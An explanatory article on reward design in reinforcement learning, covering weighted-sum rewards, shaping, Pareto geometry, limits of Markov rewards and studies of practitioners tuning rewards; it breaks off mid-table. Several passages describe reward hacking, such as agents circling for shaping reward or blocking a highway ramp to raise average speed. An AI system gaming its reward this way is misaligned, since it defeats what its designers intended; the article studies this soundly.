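# When tuning reward weights fails and the objective needs restructuring

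## How is a hand-written reward built and tuned?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. Engineers use it to train walking robots, video game opponents and, more recently, large language models. The score comes from a reward function, which someone has to supply. Researchers who test algorithms on standard benchmarks rarely have to do this, because the benchmarks include one. Roy (2024) argues in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that in real applications, the choice of reward strongly affects whether a project succeeds.

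Many engineers write the reward by hand. They list several quantities that matter, multiply each by a weight and add up the results. Then they train the agent, watch what it does and adjust the weights. This often produces a satisfactory agent, but sometimes no choice of weights gives the behaviour the engineer wanted, and the objective needs a different structure.

### Agents, policies and returns

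The agent is the part of the system that makes decisions, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state, such as a robot's position and speed. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. Training changes the policy but not the reward function.

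A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and the return is the total reward the agent collects over it. Runs differ by chance, so training searches for the policy with the highest average return. Since only the total counts, a good policy can include low-reward steps if later steps make up for them.

Most algorithms also discount the future. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to how late it comes. In the definition that Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) use in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, the discounted return of a trajectory τ is

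G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the effect with a corridor of a few cells and a reward of 1 at one end. At γ = 0, the agent has a reason to move toward the goal only from the cell next to it. At γ = 1, a step in the wrong direction from the middle does not lower the return, because the agent can still turn round and collect the same reward later. At γ = 0.9, the shortest path has the highest return. The discount factor is therefore part of the objective, and the designer has to choose it along with the reward.

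### A weighted sum for a delivery robot

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes two steps in writing an objective. The designer first identifies every attribute that matters and expresses each as a number, then combines those numbers into one. For a self-driving car, the attributes include progress, travel time, collisions, fuel, vehicle wear, passenger comfort and the effects on everyone outside the car. Designers usually combine the numbers in a weighted-sum reward, which multiplies each measured quantity, or reward term, by a fixed number and adds the results.

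Take an invented case, a wheeled robot that must carry a parcel to a point 20 metres away. Its reward at each time step might be

r = w₁ × arrival + w₂ × progress − w₃ × collisions − w₄ × energy

Arrival is 1 on the step when the robot reaches the delivery point and 0 otherwise. Progress is how many metres closer the robot gets during the step, and is negative when the robot moves away. The last two terms count contacts with objects and units of battery charge used. Suppose the engineer starts with weights of 10, 1, 2 and 0.1, and the robot can either go through a narrow gap, where it clips a shelf once, or go round the outside.

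| Route | Collisions | Energy | Return with w₃ = 2 | Return with w₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the gap | 1 | 50 | 10 + 20 − 2 − 5 = 23 | 10 + 20 − 4 − 5 = 21 |
| Round the outside | 0 | 80 | 10 + 20 − 0 − 8 = 22 | 10 + 20 − 0 − 8 = 22 |

Without discounting, the first set of weights makes clipping the shelf the better policy. The weights set how much energy use is equivalent to one collision. At w₃ = 2, a collision is penalized as much as using 20 units of energy, which is less than the 30 extra units the detour takes. At w₃ = 4, a collision is equivalent to 40 units, so the detour is the better policy.

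Published rewards are often about this size. Muslimani and colleagues note that rewards for the simulated bodies in MuJoCo Gym, a common set of benchmarks, typically have two to four terms. The reward for Lunar Lander, a small game in which the agent lands a spacecraft between two flags, has eight terms, with default weights on very different scales.

Reward weights vary a good deal in how exact they have to be. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports tests on a simulated human arm whose reward had three terms: a bonus for completing the task, the distance to the target and muscle effort. With the effort term left out, distance weights spanning three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference. In a task where the arm had to track a target, any bonus weight between 0.125 and 1 gave good performance and plausible movement. The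 effort weight needed more care, because the arm failed the task if it was too large, and the threshold depended on how the researchers modelled effort. So a hand-weighted reward isn't necessarily fragile, though this one had only three terms and a clear target to reach.

### The task metric and the reward design problem

The engineer ultimately cares about the task metric, the measure by which they judge the trained agent, rather than the return. For the delivery robot, the metric might be the share of parcels that arrive undamaged within five minutes. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, writes the metric as M(τ) and the reward as r. Metrics tend to be sparse, with 1 for success and 0 for everything else. An untrained robot that moves almost at random may never deliver a parcel, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers write a separate, denser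 reward function mainly for this reason.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the relation between the two into a formal problem. Fix an agent with its learning algorithm, a set of candidate rewards and a range of environments. Let the agent learn under each candidate and score the result by the metric (they call it fitness, because they had evolution in mind). The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest expected score. In the notation of Booth and colleagues, slightly simplified:

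r* = argmaxᵣ E[M(τ)], where τ comes from running the policy πᵣ

Here πᵣ is the policy that training produces when the reward is r, and the reward affects the score only through that policy. The problem contains two nested searches: training searches for a policy given a reward, and the designer searches for a reward given a metric. Each candidate reward requires a full training run. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* poses the same problem over a vector of reward parameters. If those parameters are the weights in a sum of fixed terms, the designer's search is weight tuning.

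An agent can sometimes score better on a metric when its reward differs from that metric, even if the metric could serve as the reward. Singh and colleagues found this in a small simulated world, a grid of 36 cells with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by one for each step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The best one gave −0.01 when the agent was only hungry and −0.05 when it was also thirsty, so thirst added a penalty of 0.04 for a hungry agent. Some rewards did better than any that ignored thirst. All of these penalised thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties worked. Other rewards favoured quenching thirst so strongly that the agent stayed well supplied with water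 but scored badly on fitness.

This happens because the agents had only 75,000 steps in which to learn. With unlimited experience, an agent could discover that water leads to food. The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the task, and a designer who switches algorithms may have to tune the reward again.

### Shaping

The reward for water is an example of shaping, which adds extra reward to speed up learning rather than to state the goal. Shaping can easily spoil an objective. In Murphy's example, a footballing agent that gets a small reward for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward while failing at what the designer wanted.

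In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles near the start. A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a simple example in which every step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step in the right direction earns an extra 3. One step forward and one back then earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that repeats this forever collects more than it would get for reaching the goal. The fix is to subtract 3 points for each step back, so that the pair loses 2 points, as it did before the extra reward was added.

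Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general version. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the quantity

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Then every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. In the discounted sum of F along a trajectory, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential at the end of the run is set to zero, only −Φ(start) remains, which is the same for every policy. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of shaping guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the task.

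Without discounting, the delivery robot's progress term has this form, with −w₂ times the distance to the goal as the potential. That is why both routes in the table collected the same 20 points for progress. Raising w₂ might speed up learning, but it would not change how the detour compares with the gap. If the engineer had counted only the metres gained and not the metres lost, the robot could have earned reward by moving back and forth.

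Ordinary shaping terms have no such protection, yet according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on these simpler, direct terms. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on autonomous driving and judged that 13 used shaping, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or for not changing lanes. They studied 8 of the 13 closely, and none of these separated its shaping from its true reward or discussed a guarantee. In one of the 8, on a racing game, the researchers admitted that the cars missed the best racing line partly because the reward held them to the middle of the track.

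Convenience is probably part of the explanation, since a rule such as "don't change lanes" concerns an action and is awkward to express as a potential over states. The theorem is also limited because it preserves the designer's original objective, including any mistakes in it.

### The tuning loop

Once a first reward exists, the work settles into a cycle. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compresses it into one line (propose, train, evaluate, revise, repeat) and mentions its joking name, "graduate student descent". For the delivery robot it goes like this:

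1. The engineer picks the terms and guesses the weights.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy on that reward.
3. The engineer watches the robot drive and, if there is an explicit task metric, computes it.
4. They look for the part of the reward that explains what went wrong (the robot clips shelves, so collisions must be too cheap) and change it.
5. They train again, and stop when the behaviour is good enough.

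Designing rewards by trial and error is nearly universal in the groups that have been studied. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. Knox and colleagues asked researchers who had published driving papers how they arrived at their rewards. In all 8 papers for which they got an account, the researchers had defined a linear reward, then adjusted the weights or revised the attributes by hand until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. Both samples are small, and the second covers only driving. Still, results this lopsided would be surprising if the practice were rare elsewhere, and Knox and colleagues suspect from informal conversations that it is common in many other domains.

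They also object on principle to editing the reward until one algorithm succeeds. The reward is supposed to define the problem, and this changes the problem to suit the solution. They make two exceptions. A designer can tune a shaping reward, because shaping is part of the solution. A designer can also revise the reward after coming to understand the task better, as when the engineer sees the robot wait in a doorway and realises that blocking doors matters.

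### Changing the weights or changing the structure

Step 4 of the loop covers two kinds of revision. Weight tuning changes only the weights, for example by raising w₃ from 2 to 4 to keep the robot off the shelves. Restructuring changes the terms, the way they combine, or the source of the objective. Suppose the robot now avoids every shelf but passes people at full speed, a few centimetres away. It touches nobody, so the collision term stays at zero whatever its weight. A heavier weight on energy might slow the robot down, but it would do so in empty aisles as well. Adding a fifth term that measures speed close to people would be a modest restructuring.

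Anyone who tunes only the weights assumes that the terms are good enough. Muslimani and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote to their weight-tuning experiment, where they take the given features to be sufficient to represent the objective. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a test of weight tuning on computer-written rewards for a racing simulator. The researchers kept each reward's terms and used gradient descent to adjust its weights, so that it agreed more closely with the reward behind their best agent trained on a computer-written reward. They then retrained with the new weights, which improved performance in one case but were not enough in another.

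When the fault lies in the reward terms or in adding them together, there are three main structural alternatives. One is to turn some penalties into constraints, which are limits the behaviour must respect. The others are to learn the reward from people's comparisons between behaviours and to infer the objective from demonstrations of the desired behaviour.

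## Why can some behaviours not be reached by changing weights?

Suppose the delivery robot now carries open cups of coffee, and training can produce only three behaviours. In A, the robot drives fast and spills a lot. In B, which the engineer wants, it drives at a moderate pace and spills half as much. In C, it stays parked and spills nothing. The reward has two terms, a speed score and the number of cups spilled, so the return for a run is speed − w × spills.

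| Behaviour | Speed | Spills | Return at w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 1.25 | w = 1.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B beats A only if 4 − 4w > 10 − 8w, which requires w > 1.5. It beats C only if 4 − 4w > 0, which requires w < 1. No value of w meets both conditions, so B never wins. Between 1 and 1.5, it has the lowest return of the three. The best policy is A for any w below 1.25 and C for any w above it.

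Adding a separate positive weight on speed would not help. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number does not change any ranking, so only the ratio of the two weights matters, and w already covers every ratio.

### The geometry of a weighted sum

On a graph with spills on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical axis, C is at the origin and A is at 8 spills and a speed of 10. The straight line between them has a slope of 1.25, so it reaches a speed of 5 at 4 spills. B has 4 spills but a speed of only 4, so it lies just below the line.

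For a given w, all outcomes with the same return lie on a line of slope w, and higher lines mean higher returns. Finding the best behaviour is like lowering a ruler tilted to slope w onto the graph from above and taking the first point it touches. A shallow ruler touches A first, a steep one touches C first, and one with a slope of exactly 1.25 touches both at once. No ruler touches B at any slope, because B sits in a dent between A and C. With more than two terms, the ruler becomes a flat sheet, which can't touch points in a dent either.

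If B had a speed of 6 with the same 4 spills, it would lie above the line, and any w between 1 and 1.5 would select it, so the ordinary tuning loop would have worked. The engineer follows the same procedure in both cases, and the outcome depends entirely on where B lies relative to its neighbours.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes the Pareto front from the convex hull. The Pareto front contains every policy that no other policy matches or beats on every objective. The convex hull contains every policy that has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights. If A, B and C are the only options, all three are on the Pareto front, since none is both faster and cleaner than another, but only A and C are on the convex hull. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, call the dents concave regions of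 the front and note that no linear weighting favours the solutions inside them.

### Tossing a coin between A and C

This changes if policies can be random. If the robot tosses a fair coin before each run and does A on heads and C on tails, it averages a speed of 5 and 4 spills, which is faster than B with the same number of spills. Any probability of A from 40% to 50% does at least as well as B on both measures, so B is a poor policy when judged by averages.

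In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) prove the general version for long-run averages, under standard assumptions. The achievable outcomes form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, and every corner on the Pareto front is optimal for some set of positive weights. Neighbouring corners differ in what the agent does in a single state, and randomising in that state reaches the points on the edge between them. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) likewise concludes that weighted sums can find all the Pareto-optimal policies once policies may be random. This is consistent with Vamplew and colleagues, because the dents exist only among policies that don't randomise.

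The result helps the engineer only if averages matter. A café that uses the coin-tossing robot gets eight spilled cups on half its runs and no coffee on the other half, and it might well prefer four spills every time. There is also no weight that makes the fair coin the only best choice. At w = 1.25 it ties with A, C and every other mixture of the two, and at any other w, A or C scores higher.

### Why the tuner swings between two bad behaviours

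Suppose the engineer starts at w = 1. The robot does A and spills eight cups, so the spill penalty seems too low. At w = 2 the robot stays parked, so the penalty seems too high. At 1.5 it still stays parked, and at 1.2 it does A and spills eight cups again. The engineer can keep halving the interval and will close in on 1.25, with the same two behaviours on either side of it. Each result looks like evidence that the weight is slightly off, so the engineer can easily keep tuning for a long time.

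*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) describes the same two failures in a navigation task with side requirements. When the penalty weights are too low, the agent ignores the requirements, and when they are too high, the penalties distract it from reaching the goal.

Sudden switches are a general feature of reward maximisation. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that when two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can move the optimal policy entirely from one to the other. *IncentRL* (2026) gives an example with a single decision. One action earns a reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of log 4 for departing from a stated preference, and the other has neither reward nor penalty. When the weight β on the penalty rises past 1/log 4, or about 0.721, the best action switches from the first to the second, and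 the reward collected drops from 1 to 0.

So a jump doesn't prove that the engineer has missed something in between. That example had only two actions. In the delivery example, the robot would still jump if B had a speed of 6, from A to B at w = 1 and from B to C at w = 1.5. The problem there is that the jump skips the behaviour the engineer wants, and the engineer can only know this by already having B in mind.

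### Making B win by rewarding spills

With these two terms, B scores highest only when the weights penalise speed and reward spills. For example, with a weight of −1 on speed and +1.25 on spills, A scores −10 + 10 = 0, B scores −4 + 5 = 1, and C scores 0. On the graph, this corresponds to pushing the ruler up from below. B lies on the outer edge of the set of outcomes, but on the side where outcomes are slow for the number of spills.

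A search that checked only which of the three behaviours scored highest would accept this reward. But suppose the robot discovers a fourth behaviour, staying parked and tipping eight cups onto the floor. This scores 10, while B scores only 1. The reward selected B only because the list contained nothing worse, and reinforcement learning can find behaviours that nobody listed. Fixing the sign of each weight to match its meaning rules out such a reward.

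### Missing quantities and wrong measures

The terms in the coffee example were sound because speed and spills were what the engineer cared about, but the choice of terms is often flawed. Something that matters may have no term, like the delivery robot's speed close to people. A term can also measure something that usually, but not always, goes along with the goal.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort such mistakes into three kinds. In misweighting, the flawed reward contains the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong. In ontological misspecification, it uses different quantities to capture the same idea. In scope misspecification, it measures the right thing in only part of the relevant time or space, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

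To see how much damage each kind does, they built nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them on a separately defined "true" reward. They then repeated this with neural networks of different sizes, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

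| Mistake | One of the cases | Rewards tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Lane changes penalised too little | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | Average speed used in place of commute time | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong scope | Speed monitored only near a merge | 1 | 1 |

In the traffic case with the wrong concept, the agent controlled a car joining a highway from a ramp, and its reward used high average speed as a stand-in for short commutes. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to park the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because many more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but the people stuck on the ramp sharply increased the average commute time. The fault was in the speed term alone, and changing its weight relative to the acceleration penalty would not have made it measure commute time.

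In the pandemic case, the reward covered public health and the economic burden of restrictions but left out political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so its policy was excellent on the two terms the reward included. But it imposed severe rules before the public could see signs of an outbreak, which Pan and colleagues counted as a political cost. No weight on average infections or average restrictions addresses this, because the problem was the timing of the restrictions.

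Their insulin case is more debatable. The reward measured the patient's medical risk, while the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, so their treatment cost more overall at $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. This is a failure for a patient who cannot afford the insulin, but many patients would pay more for lower risk. The fourth reward with a wrong concept did no harm. It encouraged the Riverraid agent to survive while shooting as little as possible, and the better agents still flew further and picked up points at checkpoints.

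Nine cases that the researchers designed themselves can't show how often each kind of mistake causes trouble in practice, and the result for wrong weights depends on how wrong the researchers made those weights. One of the three cases counted as harmless was not entirely harmless, because in Riverraid, with too small a penalty for jerky movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. I still expect the pattern to hold broadly, because slightly wrong weights give every consideration some influence, while a missing consideration has none.

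In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped suddenly as the networks grew, with a visible change in behaviour, such as the switch from merging to blocking the ramp. Pan and colleagues kept the weights fixed. Unlike the jump at w = 1.25, these drops happened because larger networks found policies that the smaller ones had missed. A reward that gives good behaviour with one network may therefore fail with a larger one. Checking whether the flawed and true rewards were correlated would have given little warning, because the correlation was positive in most of the cases, including some where the agent exploited the difference between the two rewards.

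*Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces many reward mistakes to the designer's mistaken beliefs about the agent. The designer picks a reward that would produce the right behaviour in the world they imagine, but the agent's real abilities or surroundings are different. Sometimes no reward gives the expected behaviour in both the imagined world and the real one, and the paper proposes asking the designer better questions about what they intended. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) extends the idea of a wrong concept to rewards learned from data. It models the learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is what people really find acceptable, s is a spurious feature that happened to earn approval, and α is the share that is sound. Training pushes the system toward outputs where the sum is high, which may be ones where only s is high. In one small example, training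 lowers the true rate of acceptable answers even though the reward had looked predictive beforehand.

### Goals that no reward on single steps can express

The reward functions so far are Markov, meaning the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state), not on what happened earlier. Some goals can't be expressed in this form, whatever terms the designer chooses.

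Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give an example with two states and two actions, where the agent should use each action in exactly one state. For instance, a patrol robot passes two junctions and should turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. The acceptable policies are left-right and right-left. For both to be optimal, left and right must be equally good at each junction. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes left-left and right-right optimal too.

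A robot that remembers its first turn avoids the problem, because the state at the second junction then includes that turn and the reward can depend on it. But the problem also arises outside contrived puzzles. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every configuration some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists, which is relevant later to telling a wrong weight from a wrong objective.

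Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter standard by requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just the best one. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to guide the choice among imperfect ones. Under this standard, they prove that a single Markov reward can express a goal defined on several totals, such as total speed and total spills, only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of those totals. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out "go as fast as possible while averaging at most four spills". It also rules out maximising whichever total is lowest and treating one total as strictly more important than another.

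Skalse and Abate's result on risk applies to the choice between B and the coin toss. Someone might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this caution with a utility function in which each extra unit of return counts for less than the one before. Skalse and Abate show that a designer cannot transform the return in this way by rewriting a Markov reward. If two rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already collected, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that amount. There are exceptions in environments where each state can be reached in only one way, because the state then determines the history.

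Some goals concern what the agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to the start. In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can express such a goal, but writing that reward may mean listing every state from which the agent can return. No single reward expresses the goal in all environments.

### The reward hypothesis

These results seem to conflict with the long-standing reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward can capture anything we mean by a goal. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) accept a version of it in *Reward is enough*, writing that a designer can in principle induce any behaviour by choosing a reward for that purpose. (Their main hypothesis is that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce intelligence, which is a separate claim.) Skalse and Abate partly agree with the claim about behaviour,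 since they find that any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward.

For the coffee robot, such a reward could give one point for every step that matches B. This would work, but the engineer would need to know exactly what B does in every state, and would then have little need for reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues also let the reward depend on everything that has happened so far, so their claim that rewards can represent risk-averse goals is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem about Markov rewards.

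In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues object to the remark that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, because weighted combinations miss solutions in the concave parts of the Pareto front. They would rather give the agent several rewards and let it keep them separate, which also makes it easier to adapt when priorities change. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) partly supports them by proving that several Markov rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies.

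In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly what the hypothesis requires, without affirming or rejecting it. Given some assumptions about how to interpret the hypothesis, a Markov reward can express the designer's preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over from one time step to the next. Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary from step to step, which gives the designer more freedom than a fixed γ.

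One of the classical conditions, independence, requires that someone who prefers X to Y still prefers X when both are mixed equally with a third option Z. Limits on averages can violate this condition. Suppose the goal is to go as fast as possible while averaging at most four spills. B is preferable to A because A breaks the limit. When each is mixed half and half with C, the mixture with B has a speed of 2 and 2 spills, and the mixture with A has a speed of 5 and 4 spills. Both mixtures respect the limit, so the preference reverses in favour of the faster one, which contains A. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that limits on averages can fall outside what they count as goals. An engineer who wants such a limit can reasonably conclude that independence is too strict, and can enforce the limit by other means, such as a penalty weight that the training algorithm adjusts.

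They also discuss a case of risk that memory can fix. An agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between an action worth 0 and one worth 1. If the designer dislikes variation in the total strongly enough, the best policy is to choose 1 after receiving 0 and 0 after receiving 1, so that the total is always 1. The agent can't follow this policy unless the state includes the first reward, so adding that reward to the state solves the problem.

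The same kind of repair works for the coffee robot. Suppose four spills per run are tolerable and further ones are not. If the robot keeps count, the engineer can replace the spill term with a penalty of weight v for each spill beyond the fourth. A then scores 10 − 4v, B scores 4 and C scores 0. B wins for every v above 1.5, and it beats the coin toss as well. A single numerical reward that favours B existed all along, but it wasn't a weighted sum of speed and spills. Roy and colleagues point out more generally that even if the reward hypothesis is true, the reward need not be simple, and a complex one may be beyond what a person can write by intuition. Here the new term was easy to write because the engineer already knew that spills become a problem from the fifth onward.

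## What happened when engineers kept tuning?

The coffee robot had one weight and three possible behaviours, so simple arithmetic showed that no weight would work. Engineers on real projects don't have a complete list of possible behaviours. They see only the policies that training produces, so after a series of failures they have to guess whether the next set of weights might succeed.

### Ubisoft's 399 training runs

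Roy and colleagues, some of whom worked at the games company Ubisoft, measured how quickly the odds get worse as a designer asks for more. Their agent was a video game character that had to reach a green tile in an arena. It also had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The full reward was

r = navigation − w₁ × not looking − w₂ × in lava − w₃ × out of energy

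The navigation term gave 1 for reaching the tile and a small bonus for getting closer. Each of the other terms was 1 on any step when the agent broke the corresponding requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried every combination of seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the navigation reward. They trained each agent for 3 million steps and then tested it on 1,000 runs.

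| Requirements | Agents trained | Agents that navigated well and met every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with navigation, because the character can face one way and move another. Agents met that requirement at all seven weights, and they also navigated well at weights from 0.1 to 2. Avoiding lava interferes much more. Only two of the 49 pairs of penalty weights worked, 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1. Most of the other pairs produced agents that broke a requirement or navigated poorly.

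This reward does not contain the figures 90% and 99%. A penalty of 2 per step in lava does not define 1% as an acceptable amount, so the engineer has to train an agent to find out what percentage a given weight produces.

### Did working weights exist?

The 343 failures show that none of the tested weights worked, but they don't prove that no weights would. Roy and colleagues later used constraints to train an agent that met all three requirements and two more in the same arena, so the behaviour itself was possible.

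The search could have missed good weights in several ways. It tried only seven values per weight, which left wide gaps between them. Even if the 343 settings had been a random sample, finding no successes would be compatible with almost 1% of all settings working. The agents may also have needed more training, because the constrained agents with five requirements trained for 10 million steps.

Luo and Pappas's theorem about random policies also suggests that suitable weights existed. The requirements are limits on averages and the agent's policy is partly random, so under the theorem's assumptions, the best policy that respects the limits should have the highest return for some set of weights. That policy might only tie with worse ones, though, as the coin-tossing robot did at w = 1.25.

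The most likely explanation is that good weights existed but covered a very small region. An engineer who adjusts weights by hand is unlikely to find a region that a grid of 343 runs missed. Still, a finer search might have found good weights here, whereas no weights could have made the coffee robot choose B.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash

The failures at Ubisoft were visible, but tuning can also produce an agent that looks satisfactory even though its reward is badly wrong. Knox and colleagues looked for this problem in published driving rewards, most of which researchers had adjusted by hand until the car drove acceptably.

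"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would rather leave the car parked, but 7 of the 9 reward functions for which both returns could be estimated gave the trip with the crash a higher return.

One reward for driving in a simulated city, for example, gives the car up to 5 points every tenth of a second for its speed, with the maximum at 5 metres per second, and subtracts 0.1 points for the time taken. A collision subtracts 10 points. At 5 metres per second, the car earns back those 10 points in about two tenths of a second, while a parked car only loses points.

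The other two rewards ranked the trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk they allowed. Suppose a car completes a share p of its trips and crashes halfway through the rest. Driving and staying parked have the same average return when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

The value of p that solves this equation is the indifference point. If the car succeeds more often than that, the reward favours driving. In their worked example, the returns are −5 for staying parked, 10 for a successful trip and −10 for a crash, so the equation becomes −5 = 10p − 10(1 − p). Solving it gives p = 0.25, which means this reward favours driving as long as more than one trip in four succeeds.

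To turn p into a distance, they count the successful trips per crash, p/(1 − p), and add half a trip for the one that ended in the crash:

distance per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

With trips of 1 km, the example comes to 0.33 + 0.5, or about 0.83 km per collision.

They took the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of how much being over the legal alcohol limit raises the risk. Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed as often as this drunk teenager would still score higher by driving than by staying parked. Under the strictest, so would a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the teenager. The comparison is rough, because police reports leave out many minor collisions and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

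The same formula gives the penalty needed for a stricter standard. In the example, the return for the crash trip would have to be about −15,000 instead of −10 for driving to break even at one crash per 1,000 km. So a suitable weight exists and is easy to calculate.

A crash penalty set at its true value may be useless for training. A beginner crashes constantly, so with a penalty that large, its best option is to stay parked, and it may never learn to drive. A designer who judges the reward by watching the agent will tend to settle on a smaller penalty that lets a poor driver keep practising. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, or starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

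Few designers seem to do this kind of arithmetic. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, 18 said they had evaluated their latest reward by watching the trained agent, and only 2 had scored example trajectories.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues also watched people tune a reward in a setting where good weights certainly existed. They used a version of Singh and colleagues' hungry-and-thirsty world, with the same metric, the number of steps spent not hungry. Each run lasts 200 steps, and after drinking, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

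A reward again consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. It is therefore a weighted sum of four terms, each equal to 1 in one condition and 0 in the others. Weights of 0 for both hungry conditions and 1 for both fed conditions reproduce the metric exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from this reward.

The 30 participants came from four American research universities. Most were PhD students, and all had worked with reinforcement learning or taken a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and the best results earned a $10 bonus. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 97% added shaping, although the task did not require it.

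Booth and colleagues then calculated the optimal policy for each submitted reward, which separates mistakes in the reward from failures of training. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had submitted a reward that did not encode the task.

The main cause was a habit of scoring how good each condition is. One participant reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to have drunk than to have eaten. This produced the following reward:

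| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

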